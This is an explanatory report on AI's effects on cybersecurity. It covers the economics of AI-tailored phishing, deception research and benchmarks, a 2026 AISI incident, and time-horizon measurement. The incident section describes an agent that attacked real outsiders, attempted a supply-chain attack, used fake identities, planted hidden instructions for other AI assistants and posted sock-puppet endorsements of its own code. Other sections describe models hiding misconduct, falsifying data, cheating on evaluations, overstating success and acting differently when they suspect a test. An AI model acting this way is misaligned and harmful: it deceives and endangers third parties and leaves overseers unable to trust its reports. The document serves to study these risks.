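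| Email | Cost per email | Click rate | Cost per click | Profit from 10,000 emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same text for everyone | $0.01 | 5.9% | $0.17 | $1,800 |
| Tailored by AI | $0.04 | 10.4% | $0.38 | $2,900 |
| Tailored by hand at $5.47 an hour | $0.65 | 24.2% | $2.68 | $1,300 |
| Tailored by hand at $34.55 an hour | $4.04 | 24.2% | $16.70 | −$32,700 |

The human gets more than twice as many clicks as the AI but makes less money. Even if every recipient of a hand-written email clicked, each click would cost at least 65 cents. Cheap tailoring can therefore make it profitable to research thousands of people who were never worth seven minutes of anyone's time, even if its response rate is the same as a human's or lower. Tailoring also makes every email different, which weakens filters that look for copies of known phishing messages.

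Mass mailing is still the cheapest way to get a click. Tailoring messages gets more clicks from the same people, so it is worth doing when the number of possible victims is limited, as when an attacker targets a particular company.

The profits are much less certain than the costs. The 2.35% comes from legitimate marketing, since nobody has a good figure for fraud, and the $136 is an industry estimate. The table also leaves out the cost of building the AI tool, which Heiding and colleagues estimated at about $16,000. With that cost included, they calculated that a fraudster in a low-wage country would need about 10,000 targets to break even. Their widely quoted estimate that AI makes phishing up to 50 times more profitable depends on similar assumptions.

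### What the fraud figures show

The FBI's report on internet crime in 2025 was the first in the report's 25-year history to include a section on AI. It counted 22,364 AI-related complaints, with losses of nearly $893 million, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*. Reported losses from all internet crime that year totaled $20.9 billion, according to SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026). AI-related complaints made up about 4% of those losses and 2% of all complaints.

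Those complaints involved an average of about $40,000, roughly double the average for all complaints. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. These scams are expensive with or without AI, so the higher average doesn't show that AI makes fraud more lucrative. The FBI lists investment scams as the costliest type of internet crime in 2025, at $8.6 billion, ahead of business email compromise, in which criminals use or imitate a company's email accounts, at $3 billion.

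SecureWorld calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling", and the FBI also says the true figure may be higher. Many victims can't know that AI wrote the messages that fooled them. But the count includes complaints that merely mention AI, and some victims may blame it wrongly. Even where a criminal did use AI, the fraud might have worked without it. The figure therefore measures losses that people have connected with AI, rather than losses that AI caused. The news headline *AI-powered scams cost Americans billions; here's why it could get worse* (Hanford-Ostmann and Liebergen, 2026) gives a higher cost than the FBI's count supports for 2025.

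The best evidence that criminals use AI comes from Gressel and colleagues, who interviewed 145 insiders from romance-baiting operations in Southeast Asia, many of them trafficked and forced to work there. The study doesn't give a figure for losses. All 34 people interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT daily, mainly to polish messages, translate and draft replies. Nobody described a scam that AI ran from start to finish. Senior staff took over to extract the money, and insiders said that trafficked workers still cost less than paying for a model. The savings in the table above don't apply to a gang that hardly pays its workers.

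AI-written phishing was uncommon in 2024. *Enhancing User Resilience Against AI-Augmented Phishing* (2026) cites an analysis of 386,000 malicious emails from that year, which classed 4.7% as AI-written. The share has probably grown since, though it is getting harder to measure as AI text becomes more natural. The NCSC's annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), predicts that AI will make attackers faster and more efficient and let them work at a larger scale, without fundamentally changing their goals.

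### Filters, training and passkeys

An email filter has to recognise harmful messages whether a person or an AI wrote them. Many honest people now use AI to write their emails, so evidence of AI authorship isn't much use on its own. Heiding and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge 381 emails, and it caught 97% of the phishing emails and flagged none of the 18 legitimate ones. With so few legitimate emails in the test, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 15%, which would make a filter unusable in an office. The model also missed about a fifth of the everyday phishing emails, though it caught all of the experts' emails.

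A commercial filter did far worse in the German trial. The university's system flagged only one of the 3,949 emails the researchers exposed it to, though they point out that it could have caught many more by looking for the sender names they reused. Heiding and Lermen argue that content alone can never show whether an email is malicious, because a legitimate one can have identical wording. They prefer cryptographic proof of who sent a message. That would help against impostors, but not against an attacker using a real colleague's stolen account.

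Czybik and colleagues cite trials of staff training with mixed results. At their university, the click rate for standard phishing fell from 5–7% in 2024 to about 4%, perhaps because of training, though holidays and unused accounts may also explain the drop. The same trained staff still clicked on 10% of the tailored emails. In *Improving Phishing Resilience with AI-Generated Training*, Greco, Desolda and colleagues (2025) found significant learning gains among 480 people who took AI-written courses, but better test scores don't guarantee fewer clicks months later. Click rates also depend heavily on the pretext, so a company's rate can fall each year because its test emails are easier to recognize, even if its staff haven't improved.

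Some people will always click, so it makes sense to limit the harm a click can do. A passkey replaces the password with a secret key on the user's phone or computer. When the user signs in, the device uses the key to answer a one-off challenge from the website, but only if the site's address matches the one for which the user created the passkey. A fake login page has a different address, so it gets nothing it can use, even if it fools the user. One-time codes are weaker, because a person who types a password into a fake page will often type in the code as well.

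Passkeys protect only the sign-in. An attacker may still get in if the website accepts a password as a fallback, or if malware steals the token that keeps a user logged in. Limiting each employee's access reduces the damage in those cases. Passkeys also can't stop someone from willingly sending money to a fraudster, so companies confirm changes to payment details by calling a number they already have, and banks check unusual transfers. An 85-year-old retired doctor who clicked in Heiding and Lermen's trial had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank declined the payment.

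## Deception: when an AI system misleads

In the trials above, AI partners and phishing emails deceived people because researchers had told a model to do it. An AI system can also mislead people without being asked to, including its own users.

### A definition and its hard cases

*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) defines deception as "the systematic inducement of false beliefs" in pursuit of an outcome other than the truth. Under this definition, a true statement can be deceptive. For example, an agent misleads a programmer if it reports the nine tests a program passed but omits the tenth, which the program failed. This counts as deception if the agent does it regularly and the omission makes its work look finished.

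A false answer given by mistake usually falls outside the definition, because the error serves no purpose. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, classes invented facts of this kind as reliability failures. But it also describes how training can blur the line between mistakes and deception. Developers reward models for answers that seem helpful, and a model may learn from this to answer confidently when it doesn't know. One way to tell the difference is to check whether the errors lean in one direction. A careless agent would sometimes report finished work as unfinished. If it nearly always reports unfinished work as finished instead, training probably rewarded those errors.

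Whether a model playing a role on instruction deceives someone depends on whether that person knows about the role. A user who asks a chatbot to play a murder suspect isn't deceived by its false alibi. In the romance-baiting experiment by Gressel and colleagues, the AI also played a role, but the volunteers believed they were texting a human.

A lie that a model tells for a user, such as a fake bank email requested by a fraudster, counts as deception. The model deceives the recipient while being honest with the fraudster. Such a case shows how well the model can deceive and how readily it obeys, but not whether it would deceive anyone on its own initiative.

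An AI agent may lie to finish a task even though nobody asked it to. For example, it might tell a system administrator that its manager has approved a request when no manager has. The user, who only wanted the task done, may never find out. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI agents, plots such incidents by how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended and how deceptive it was. An agent that openly deletes files it had no permission to touch can rate high on the first scale and low on the second.

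Taken literally, the definition by Park and colleagues covers only deception that works, since it requires someone to end up with a false belief. Most tests count attempts instead, because the target is simulated. Attempts better measure what a model is inclined to do, but only successes show how much damage it could cause.

### Accuracy and honesty

A model that has learned something false and repeats it is inaccurate but honest. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, argue that many tests of honesty measure accuracy instead, so a model can improve its score just by knowing more. Their benchmark measures the two separately. The model first answers a neutral question, meant to reveal what it believes. It then answers again under pressure to lie, such as instructions to protect a company's reputation. The model is accurate if its first answer is true, and dishonest if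 its second answer contradicts the first.

| Neutral answer | Answer under pressure | Accurate? | Honest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | Yes | Yes |
| True | False | Yes | No |
| False | The same falsehood | No | Yes |
| False | True | No | No |

Larger models were more accurate on the MASK benchmark but no more honest. Most leading models of early 2025 did well on existing truthfulness tests but still lied often under pressure.

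*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes MASK as a benchmark of more than 1,500 examples in six categories. In some, the model has to report a well-known fact or admit to an earlier falsehood. In others, the user asks it to continue a draft that contains false claims or to produce disinformation. The benchmark therefore mixes lies told for a user with lies that nobody directly requested. A low score is good evidence that people can get a model to lie for them, but weaker evidence that the model will lie to its user.

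### Whether a model can intend anything

In everyday speech, a liar knows that a claim is false and wants someone else to believe it. Some researchers doubt that a language model can know or want anything in this sense. It learned to write from text that contains many lies, so it may be imitating them when it produces one. Others reply that an agent may plan a false story in its written reasoning, keep it consistent for hours and revise it when challenged. They argue that the most reliable way to predict such a system is to treat it as having beliefs and goals. The two sides mostly disagree about what it takes to have a goal, and no experiment has settled that question yet.

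Researchers can study deception without settling whether the deceiver intends it. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey with the same title as the paper by Park and colleagues, takes its definition from the theory of signalling in animals. Certain female fireflies, for example, copy the flashes of another species and eat the males that respond. Biologists can measure how often this works without knowing what the firefly intends.

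The same goes for most of the findings on AI. Without assuming that a model has an inner life, researchers can count how often an agent's report contradicts its actions, how many people believe the report, and whether pressure or training changes the rate. MASK uses only a thin notion of belief, since it just compares a model's answers. The dispute matters more for assigning blame and predicting behavior. If a model had a stable goal of concealing something, it would probably pursue that goal in unfamiliar situations too, whereas a habit copied from its training text might not carry over.

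### From a stock trader to training against covert actions

The best-known early experiment dates from November 2023. Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a London organisation that studies deception by AI, had OpenAI's GPT-4 run a simulated stock portfolio for an invented company. Management disapproved of insider trading but was pressing for better results. The model then received a tip about a coming merger. GPT-4 traded on the tip and, without being told to deceive, consistently hid the real reason for the trade when reporting to its manager. The researchers detected the concealment by comparing the report with the reasoning the model wrote in a private scratchpad.

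The experiment showed that a model trained to be honest could deceive its own user to cover up misconduct. It could not measure how often this happens in normal use, because it used a single scenario designed to strongly tempt the model.

By September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research were trying to train models not to deceive. They focused on "covert actions", such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. They gave models written principles against acting covertly and trained them to reason about those principles before acting. Across 26 evaluations that differed substantially from the training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for OpenAI's o3 model, and from 8.7% to 0.3% for the smaller o4-mini.

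The failure rate fell roughly thirtyfold to 0.4%, or one run in 250, and the improvement carried over to situations the models had not trained on. But some of the remaining failures were serious, and the models may have behaved better partly because they recognised the tests.

### Honesty in a 2026 system card

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, compares Astra, released in September 2026, with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one test, OpenAI chose coding tasks likely to provoke dishonesty and counted misleading final reports, such as claims to have checked something the model had never checked. Sol's rate was four times Astra's. In another test, the models needed a web search but the search tool was broken. Sol failed to admit this ten times as often as Astra.

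Apollo Research found a larger gap between Astra and Sol in a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), and Sol in 36 of 100 (36%). When the instructions explained that inaccurate data would cause harm, Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 runs. However, in some follow-up conversations about its earlier false labels, Astra repeated the false claims or withheld a correction.

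OpenAI also replayed 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models. Serious misbehaviour, which includes more than deception, was rare. An automated monitor flagged it in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. The monitor flagged milder problems in 13.6% of Astra's runs and 19.5% of Sol's. OpenAI's typical examples of these are overstated confidence and exaggerated success, which a careful user would want to know about.

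### The AISI incident of July 2026

The evidence so far comes from simulations and replayed tasks. In 2026, models also broke into real companies' systems during tests by Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI, but the clearest published case of an agent trying to deceive real people comes from the AI Security Institute.

According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute was comparing two of its cyber ranges by running seven models on them, for a total of 122 runs. The task was to break into a simulated network and retrieve a protected piece of data. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. It did not ask the agents to deceive anyone or tell them to leave anything outside the simulated network alone.

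On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system through an anonymity network. The institute stopped every run within an hour. It later found that agents had taken 19 separate actions against real people or organisations over four days, in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in their 44 runs combined.

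Most of the deceit came from a single Mythos 5 run. The agent searched the internet for terms related to its task and found a public software project, which it seems to have mistaken for part of the challenge. It then attempted a supply-chain attack, which means getting malicious code into software that other people will install. It submitted the code as a fix for a crash and wrote to the project's two maintainers under invented identities. It also planted hidden instructions meant to make other people's AI coding assistants run the code.

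A member of the public became suspicious, tested the code in an isolated environment and warned that it was malware. Willison (2026), a software developer who reviewed AISI's technical report on his blog, reproduces what happened next. The agent denied that its code downloaded or ran anything. It then posted from a second account that it had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong. It had planned to wait a few minutes before posting this so that it would look like independent feedback. The agent then used the first account to publicly thank the second for its "independent verification". It also edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new name.

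None of these attempts worked. A maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm, although the agent briefly had access to the isolated environment where the member of the public ran the code. AISI admits that several attempts came close to succeeding and that stopping them depended on people being vigilant.

AISI thinks the agent was simply trying to complete its task. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe that no legitimate solution existed, which may have pushed it towards more extreme methods. But the same behaviour occurred in runs with correct instructions.

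People disagree about how alarming this is. *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, by the security expert Schneier (2026), examines the published instructions and concludes that the models found loopholes in the rules rather than broke them. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell made a similar point in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She worries that talk of AI "going rogue" hides the human decisions behind the incident. In the same article, Hobbhahn, who now runs Apollo Research, took the incident as a sign that the problem is hard to fix. Similar behaviour has appeared at several companies, all of which have strong financial reasons to prevent it.

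Schneier and Mitchell argue persuasively that the agent did not disobey. It was told to get into a network and had internet access, and no explicit instruction barred it from using that access on outsiders. But posing as an independent reviewer is deceptive whether or not a rule forbids it, and most people who hire a security tester would not expect to have to forbid it. Anthropic's own assessment found severe overreach and dishonesty, according to *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026).

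A later experiment supports the view that the wording of instructions matters. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra in a simulation based on the incident, with no access to a real network. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%), with some of the attacks using fake identities. When the instructions more clearly ruled out internet access, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often asked the user for permission first, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies.

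AISI reports that Astra did this more often than earlier OpenAI models, although the system card's other results show Astra being more honest than Sol. The two findings are compatible because most of OpenAI's honesty tests cover what a model tells its user, while AISI's simulation covers how it treats strangers who stand in the way of its goal. A developer can evidently make a model more honest with its users without improving how it treats strangers.

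### When a model suspects a test

In the 2010s, Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised an emissions test and cut pollution only during the test. A language model can behave differently in a test without being programmed to. Its training data includes a lot of writing about AI evaluations, so it may recognise a scenario as a test if it involves a fictional company and a convenient opportunity to misbehave.

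A model's suspicion that it is being tested can distort the results in either direction. The model may behave well because it suspects a test, and so look more honest than it would be at work, or behave recklessly because it thinks nothing is real, and so look more dangerous. The 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo found causal evidence for the first effect, with models acting covertly less often when they were more aware of being tested.

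AI models now commonly show awareness of being tested. In Apollo's tests, Astra's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41% of samples, compared with 28% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. Astra's figure was 51% when it had the most time to think. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its real tendencies, partly because of this awareness and partly because Apollo had only three days for testing.

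Replaying real work makes the tasks look less like tests. In OpenAI's replayed coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed signs of awareness of being tested only 9.6% of the time. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed such signs, Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. To check how realistic the replays were, OpenAI had another model compare each one with the original and pick the real one. It wrongly chose Astra's replay 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Replays give better evidence than invented scenarios, but they can't account for awareness that doesn't appear in a model's written reasoning.

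The July incident raises the opposite possibility, that Mythos 5 attacked real people because it thought they were part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined this for AISI by recreating the evaluation as a simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

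When a model remarks that "this is only a test", the remark is a weak reason to dismiss what the model does next, because it may be a rationalisation or the model may have no settled view. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour deserves less weight when the model suspects a test, because the suspicion may be the reason for it.

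### Deception in cyber operations

Attackers have always lied to their targets, most often to defraud ordinary employees. In the July incident, the agent instead targeted the volunteers who decide what enters a piece of shared software, where one mistaken approval can affect everyone who installs it. Such projects rely on reviewers to check each other's judgement, and a single agent with several accounts can fake that check. A second opinion from an unknown account is therefore much less reliable than it used to be. The agent also tried to fool other AI systems, which may be easier to mislead than a wary human and can act on a false message within seconds.

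An agent can also mislead the person running it. A company might ask an agent to install a security fix on 300 servers. If the agent reports success when 12 of them have rejected the fix, the company will stop looking for a problem it still has. The company can guard against this by checking the servers with a separate tool, whether the agent was confused or had learned that reports of success earn approval. Criminals have the same problem, since an agent that exaggerates what it has stolen wastes their time.

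Models can also mislead the people who test them in this way. In July 2026, AISI reported that it found cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber capability. A model that reaches the answer by a shortcut gets credit for a skill it may not have, unless someone reads the record of what it did.

Defenders also use deception. A honeypot is a decoy, such as a fake server or an account with a tempting name. Honest employees have no reason to touch it, so any contact with it is a warning that an intruder is in the network. The decoy also wastes the intruder's time and lets the defender watch what the intruder does.

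There is some evidence that AI agents fall for decoys such as honeypots. OpenAI took the hardest problems from a hacking benchmark and planted a second copy of each answer in a nearby service that was outside the assignment and easier to break into. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, mounted a substantial attack on the planted service in 55% of runs at its highest reasoning setting. OpenAI designed this as a test of restraint, but it also suggests that an agent stuck on a well-defended system will turn to an easier one nearby, which is what a honeypot offers. In another case, a Mythos 5 agent followed a false trail that nobody had planted and spent more than a day attacking an unrelated software project.

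GPT-6 Astra never attacked the planted service, possibly because it was outside the model's assignment. A criminal would assign it the whole network, so decoys may still work against newer models. A bigger concern for defenders is that agents may learn to recognise decoys, and Sol's reasoning already included some speculation about how the honeypot had been set up. But language models should also make decoys cheaper and more convincing, since they can fill a fake server with years of plausible emails and documents. A suspicious intruder then has to spend time working out which systems are real, and each wrong guess can set off an alarm.

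## How long a task AI can finish alone

Whether a model can carry out a long intrusion depends partly on its time horizon. This is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long a human expert would need. METR introduced the measure for software work in March 2025, and other researchers soon applied it to hacking.

### How the measurement works

Researchers choose tasks that a computer can mark, ranging from a few seconds' work to a day or more, and pay skilled people to do them as fast as they can. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so a task that one expert finishes in one hour and another in four counts as a two-hour task. If nobody has produced a usable time, an expert estimates one.

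The model then attempts each task several times, and the researchers fit a curve to its success rate. The curve that METR (2026) sets out in a note on its modelling assumptions is equivalent to

p = 1 / (1 + (L / h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success and L is the time a human needs. The researchers choose h and β to fit the model's results. When L equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. β controls how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 and solving for L gives an 80% horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/β).

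The gap between the two horizons can be large, so a horizon is hard to interpret without its success rate. In METR's tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours but an 80% horizon of just over one hour, which gives a β of about 0.6.

A time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not agents, which are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. Checking 1,000 servers for the same flaw still counts as a short task, because it repeats the same work, whereas a break-in in which each discovery determines the next step is a long one.

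A 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and a model may always solve some of them and never solve others. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, a range that includes its horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 always solved about a third of these tasks, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying would help an attacker only on the tasks with mixed results.

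A defender can't tell from the curve whether an AI intruder that has survived its first hour is more likely to succeed. Ord suggested in 2025 that the risk of failure per minute might be constant, which would give each agent a half-life, as a radioactive substance has. The 80% horizon would then be about a third of the 50% horizon, but Opus 4.6's was about a tenth. Ord later concluded that the risk probably falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that the curve can't establish this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant risk, would produce the same curve.

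### From a horizon to a doubling time

AISI applies the method to self-contained hacking tasks, in which a model has to find and exploit weaknesses in a target system. It sets the required success rate at 80% and limits the model to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of 16 minutes under these conditions, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* from May 2026.

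To measure progress, AISI fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models over time:

H(t) = H0 × 2^(t/d)

The horizon after t months is H = H0 × 2^(t/d), where H0 is the starting horizon and d is the doubling time in months. Starting from 16 minutes, a doubling time of 8 months gives 16 × 2^(12/8), or about 45 minutes, after a year. A doubling time of 4.7 months gives about 94 minutes. After two years the two rates give about 2 hours and 9 hours, so a modest difference in the estimate of d soon produces a large difference in H.

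In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared (models that work through a problem in writing before answering). Leaving out any one model keeps the revised estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then performed well above the trend. AISI said in May that it couldn't yet tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

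By the middle of the year, AISI's *More compute, more capability* put the best models at roughly 2 hours with the same token limit. Sonnet 4.5 was released in September 2025, and nine months of growth at the February rate would have raised its 16 minutes to only about an hour. The comparison is rough because the figures come from separate analyses, but it shows no sign of a return to the earlier trend.

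### Estimates from other researchers

Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, used ten professional security experts and 291 tasks to make its own estimate for hacking. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the best models of early 2026 had a 50% horizon of about three hours. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives doubling times for software tasks in days, which are converted to months in the table.

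| Estimate | Tasks | Success rate | Models released since | Doubling time in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, February 2026 | Hacking | 80% | Late 2024 | 4.7 |
| Lyptus, 2026 | Hacking | 50% | 2019 | 9.8 |
| Lyptus, 2026 | Hacking | 50% | 2024 | 5.7 |
| METR, January 2026 | Software | 50% | 2019 | 6.4 |
| METR, January 2026 | Software | 50% | 2023 | 4.3 |
| METR, January 2026 | Software | 50% | 2024 | 2.9 |

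Both Lyptus and METR found faster growth in recent years than over the whole period. The estimates that start in 2023 or later imply that the horizon grows between fourfold and seventeenfold a year. Part of that spread comes from the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, because the new set lowered the scores of older models and raised those of newer ones. AISI, using METR's data at 80% success from late 2024 onwards, calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months, which is close to its own figure for hacking.

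Researchers agree much less about the horizons themselves. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) describes a June 2025 estimate in which the horizon for hacking doubled about every 5 months but was only 6 minutes at 50% success. At that rate, it would have reached about 18 minutes by February 2026, but Lyptus's best models from that month had a horizon ten times longer. Most of the difference must come from the methods. For example, Peters gave the models a single attempt at each task.

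### The latest figures

METR published its newest results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR had warned since May that its old tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and the update adds much longer tasks. According to a report by The Information, cited in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish software tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task that models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

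The models did much worse on work that requires judgement. METR's staff asked them to design new tests of AI and found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Much of hacking is probably closer to the software tasks, because an agent can run an exploit and see whether it works, but decisions about which of a company's secrets are worth stealing are harder to check.

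The latest figures for hacking are older. AISI's blog listed no new cyber time horizon as of 25 November 2026. The institute's mid-year estimates predate GPT-6 Astra, so they are very likely too low for the best models now.

### Which way the errors point

The token limit makes models look weaker than they are. Longer tasks take more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. When AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million, the time horizon of the best models rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. When Lyptus gave GPT-5.3 Codex 10 million tokens instead of 2 million, the model's horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5.

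The limit also somewhat understates growth, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. AISI found that the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens, which would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to about 2.9. AISI keeps the low limit to compare models over time, and because without a limit the models succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon.

Near-perfect scores make the horizon hard to estimate, even with the limit in place. Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them. To find the task length at which a model's success rate drops to 80%, researchers need tasks that it often fails. Without them, researchers can tell that the horizon is long, but it could be several times longer than they estimate.

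The fitted curve then depends heavily on the easy tasks. When METR recalculated Opus 4.6's 50% horizon as if the model had solved every task shorter than 15 minutes, the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the model was credited with more successes. A few failures on easy tasks had made the curve flatter, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. Fitting other reasonable curves lowers the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raises their 80% horizons by up to 100%. If the same is true of AISI's data, its 80% figures are more likely to be too low than too high.

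AISI has only six tasks that take eight hours or more, and a different six might have been easier or harder for AI, so its result could be biased in either direction. METR had 31 such tasks in January 2026, but its results still depended heavily on which tasks it included. Leaving out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the total, cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to just over 7, almost entirely because of a handful of machine-learning problems. METR's 95% confidence interval for the model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, as Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

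The human times are also uncertain. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks, and it calculates that a fifth of its estimates are wrong by more than a factor of four. The tasks that look longest probably include many that the experts overestimated, which inflates the 50% horizons of the best models. Correcting for this might cut those horizons by 30%, though METR can't rule out anything from 0% to 60%. The same errors tend to make 80% horizons too short.

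METR's human testers also lack the background knowledge of someone who does the job every day, so they take longer on each task than an insider would. Using their times to measure task length therefore overstates what a model could do for an employer. This matters less for hacking, because a human attacker usually starts as an outsider too.

Errors in the human times affect the doubling time much less than the horizons themselves. If every task takes half as long as the researchers think, every model's horizon halves and the growth rate stays the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time never changed by as much as 10%, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The growth rate could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger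 experts, which can't be determined from the public data.

The most important bias for security comes from the test tasks, which are self-contained, have a clear goal and lack defenders. This makes a model look more capable than it would be on a real network, where a failed attempt may set off an alarm, so an attacker can't count on the retries that a test allows. Undetected cheating also makes models look more capable than they are.

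Nobody has measured the size of this bias for hacking, but figures from other work suggest that it could be large. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style horizons at 80% success with data on AI's performance in real work at OpenAI and Google. The benchmark horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap may arise because the benchmark horizons were extrapolated from a general index of ability rather than measured by METR. Even so, the gap is much larger than any of the corrections to the human times.

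### What a doubling time can predict

A doubling time is a reasonable guide to the next few months. A defender can use it to plan for agents that will soon complete somewhat longer tasks than today's, and to decide how often to revisit that plan. But even short-term forecasts can miss. In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a 50% horizon of 24 hours for software tasks by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, and by November the best models had reached about a working week, though on a different set of tasks.

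The formula is much worse at predicting when AI will reach a given ability. Going from 16 minutes to eight hours takes 4.9 doublings, or 23 months at AISI's rate of one doubling every 4.7 months, which gives a date of August 2027. But AISI measured a horizon of about 14 hours in mid-2026 just by allowing more tokens. The date therefore depends as much on how much an attacker is willing to spend on tokens as on the next generation of models.

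Doublings of the time horizon aren't equal steps in difficulty either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that METR's tasks get only slightly harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes, and much harder after that. A model therefore needs a far smaller improvement to go from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Steady growth up to 30 minutes doesn't guarantee the same pace from there to 5 hours, although the software horizon has kept growing quickly well past 5 hours.

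AISI describes its curve as neither a prediction nor a fixed law, and says it can't show how well these abilities would work against defended systems. A doubling time also can't predict the number of attacks, which depends on what criminals want and what else they could do with the money.

Predicting how existing abilities will spread is safer. Lyptus found that open-weight models trail closed ones by about 5.7 months in hacking, and AISI reported a gap of 4 to 7 months for two leading open-weight models in mid-2026. If that gap holds, by mid-2027 anyone will be able to run a model with roughly today's best hacking skills on a private machine.

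## Coding: whether "near-superhuman" is right

A time horizon doesn't show how a model's code compares with a good programmer's. Some people call AI's coding ability "near-superhuman". That could mean a model writes short programs better than a typical programmer, beats the best people in a timed contest, repairs real software better than its maintainers do, or can run a large project for months.

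By the end of 2025, AI models wrote short programs better than most programmers and had outscored the best university teams in a major programming contest. They fix many bugs in real software, but maintainers would reject a good part of those fixes. There is no good evidence yet of a model running a large project for months without human direction.

### Short programs and timed contests

Each problem in a programming contest states exactly what a program must compute, and a computer checks the program against hidden test cases. In February 2025, OpenAI estimated that GPT-4o would rank in the 11th percentile of users on Codeforces, a contest website, and that o3, announced seven months after GPT-4o, would rank in the 99.8th. Most working programmers never train for contests, so o3 was far better at these puzzles than a typical programmer.

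The best human contestants lost their lead over AI later in 2025. In August, an OpenAI system scored high enough for a gold medal at the International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for secondary-school students, and would have placed sixth among 330 contestants. In September, OpenAI's models solved all 12 problems at the world finals of the ICPC, a contest for university teams of three. Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10, and the best human team solved 11. The models had the same five hours as the human teams, but the companies didn't say how much computing power they used.

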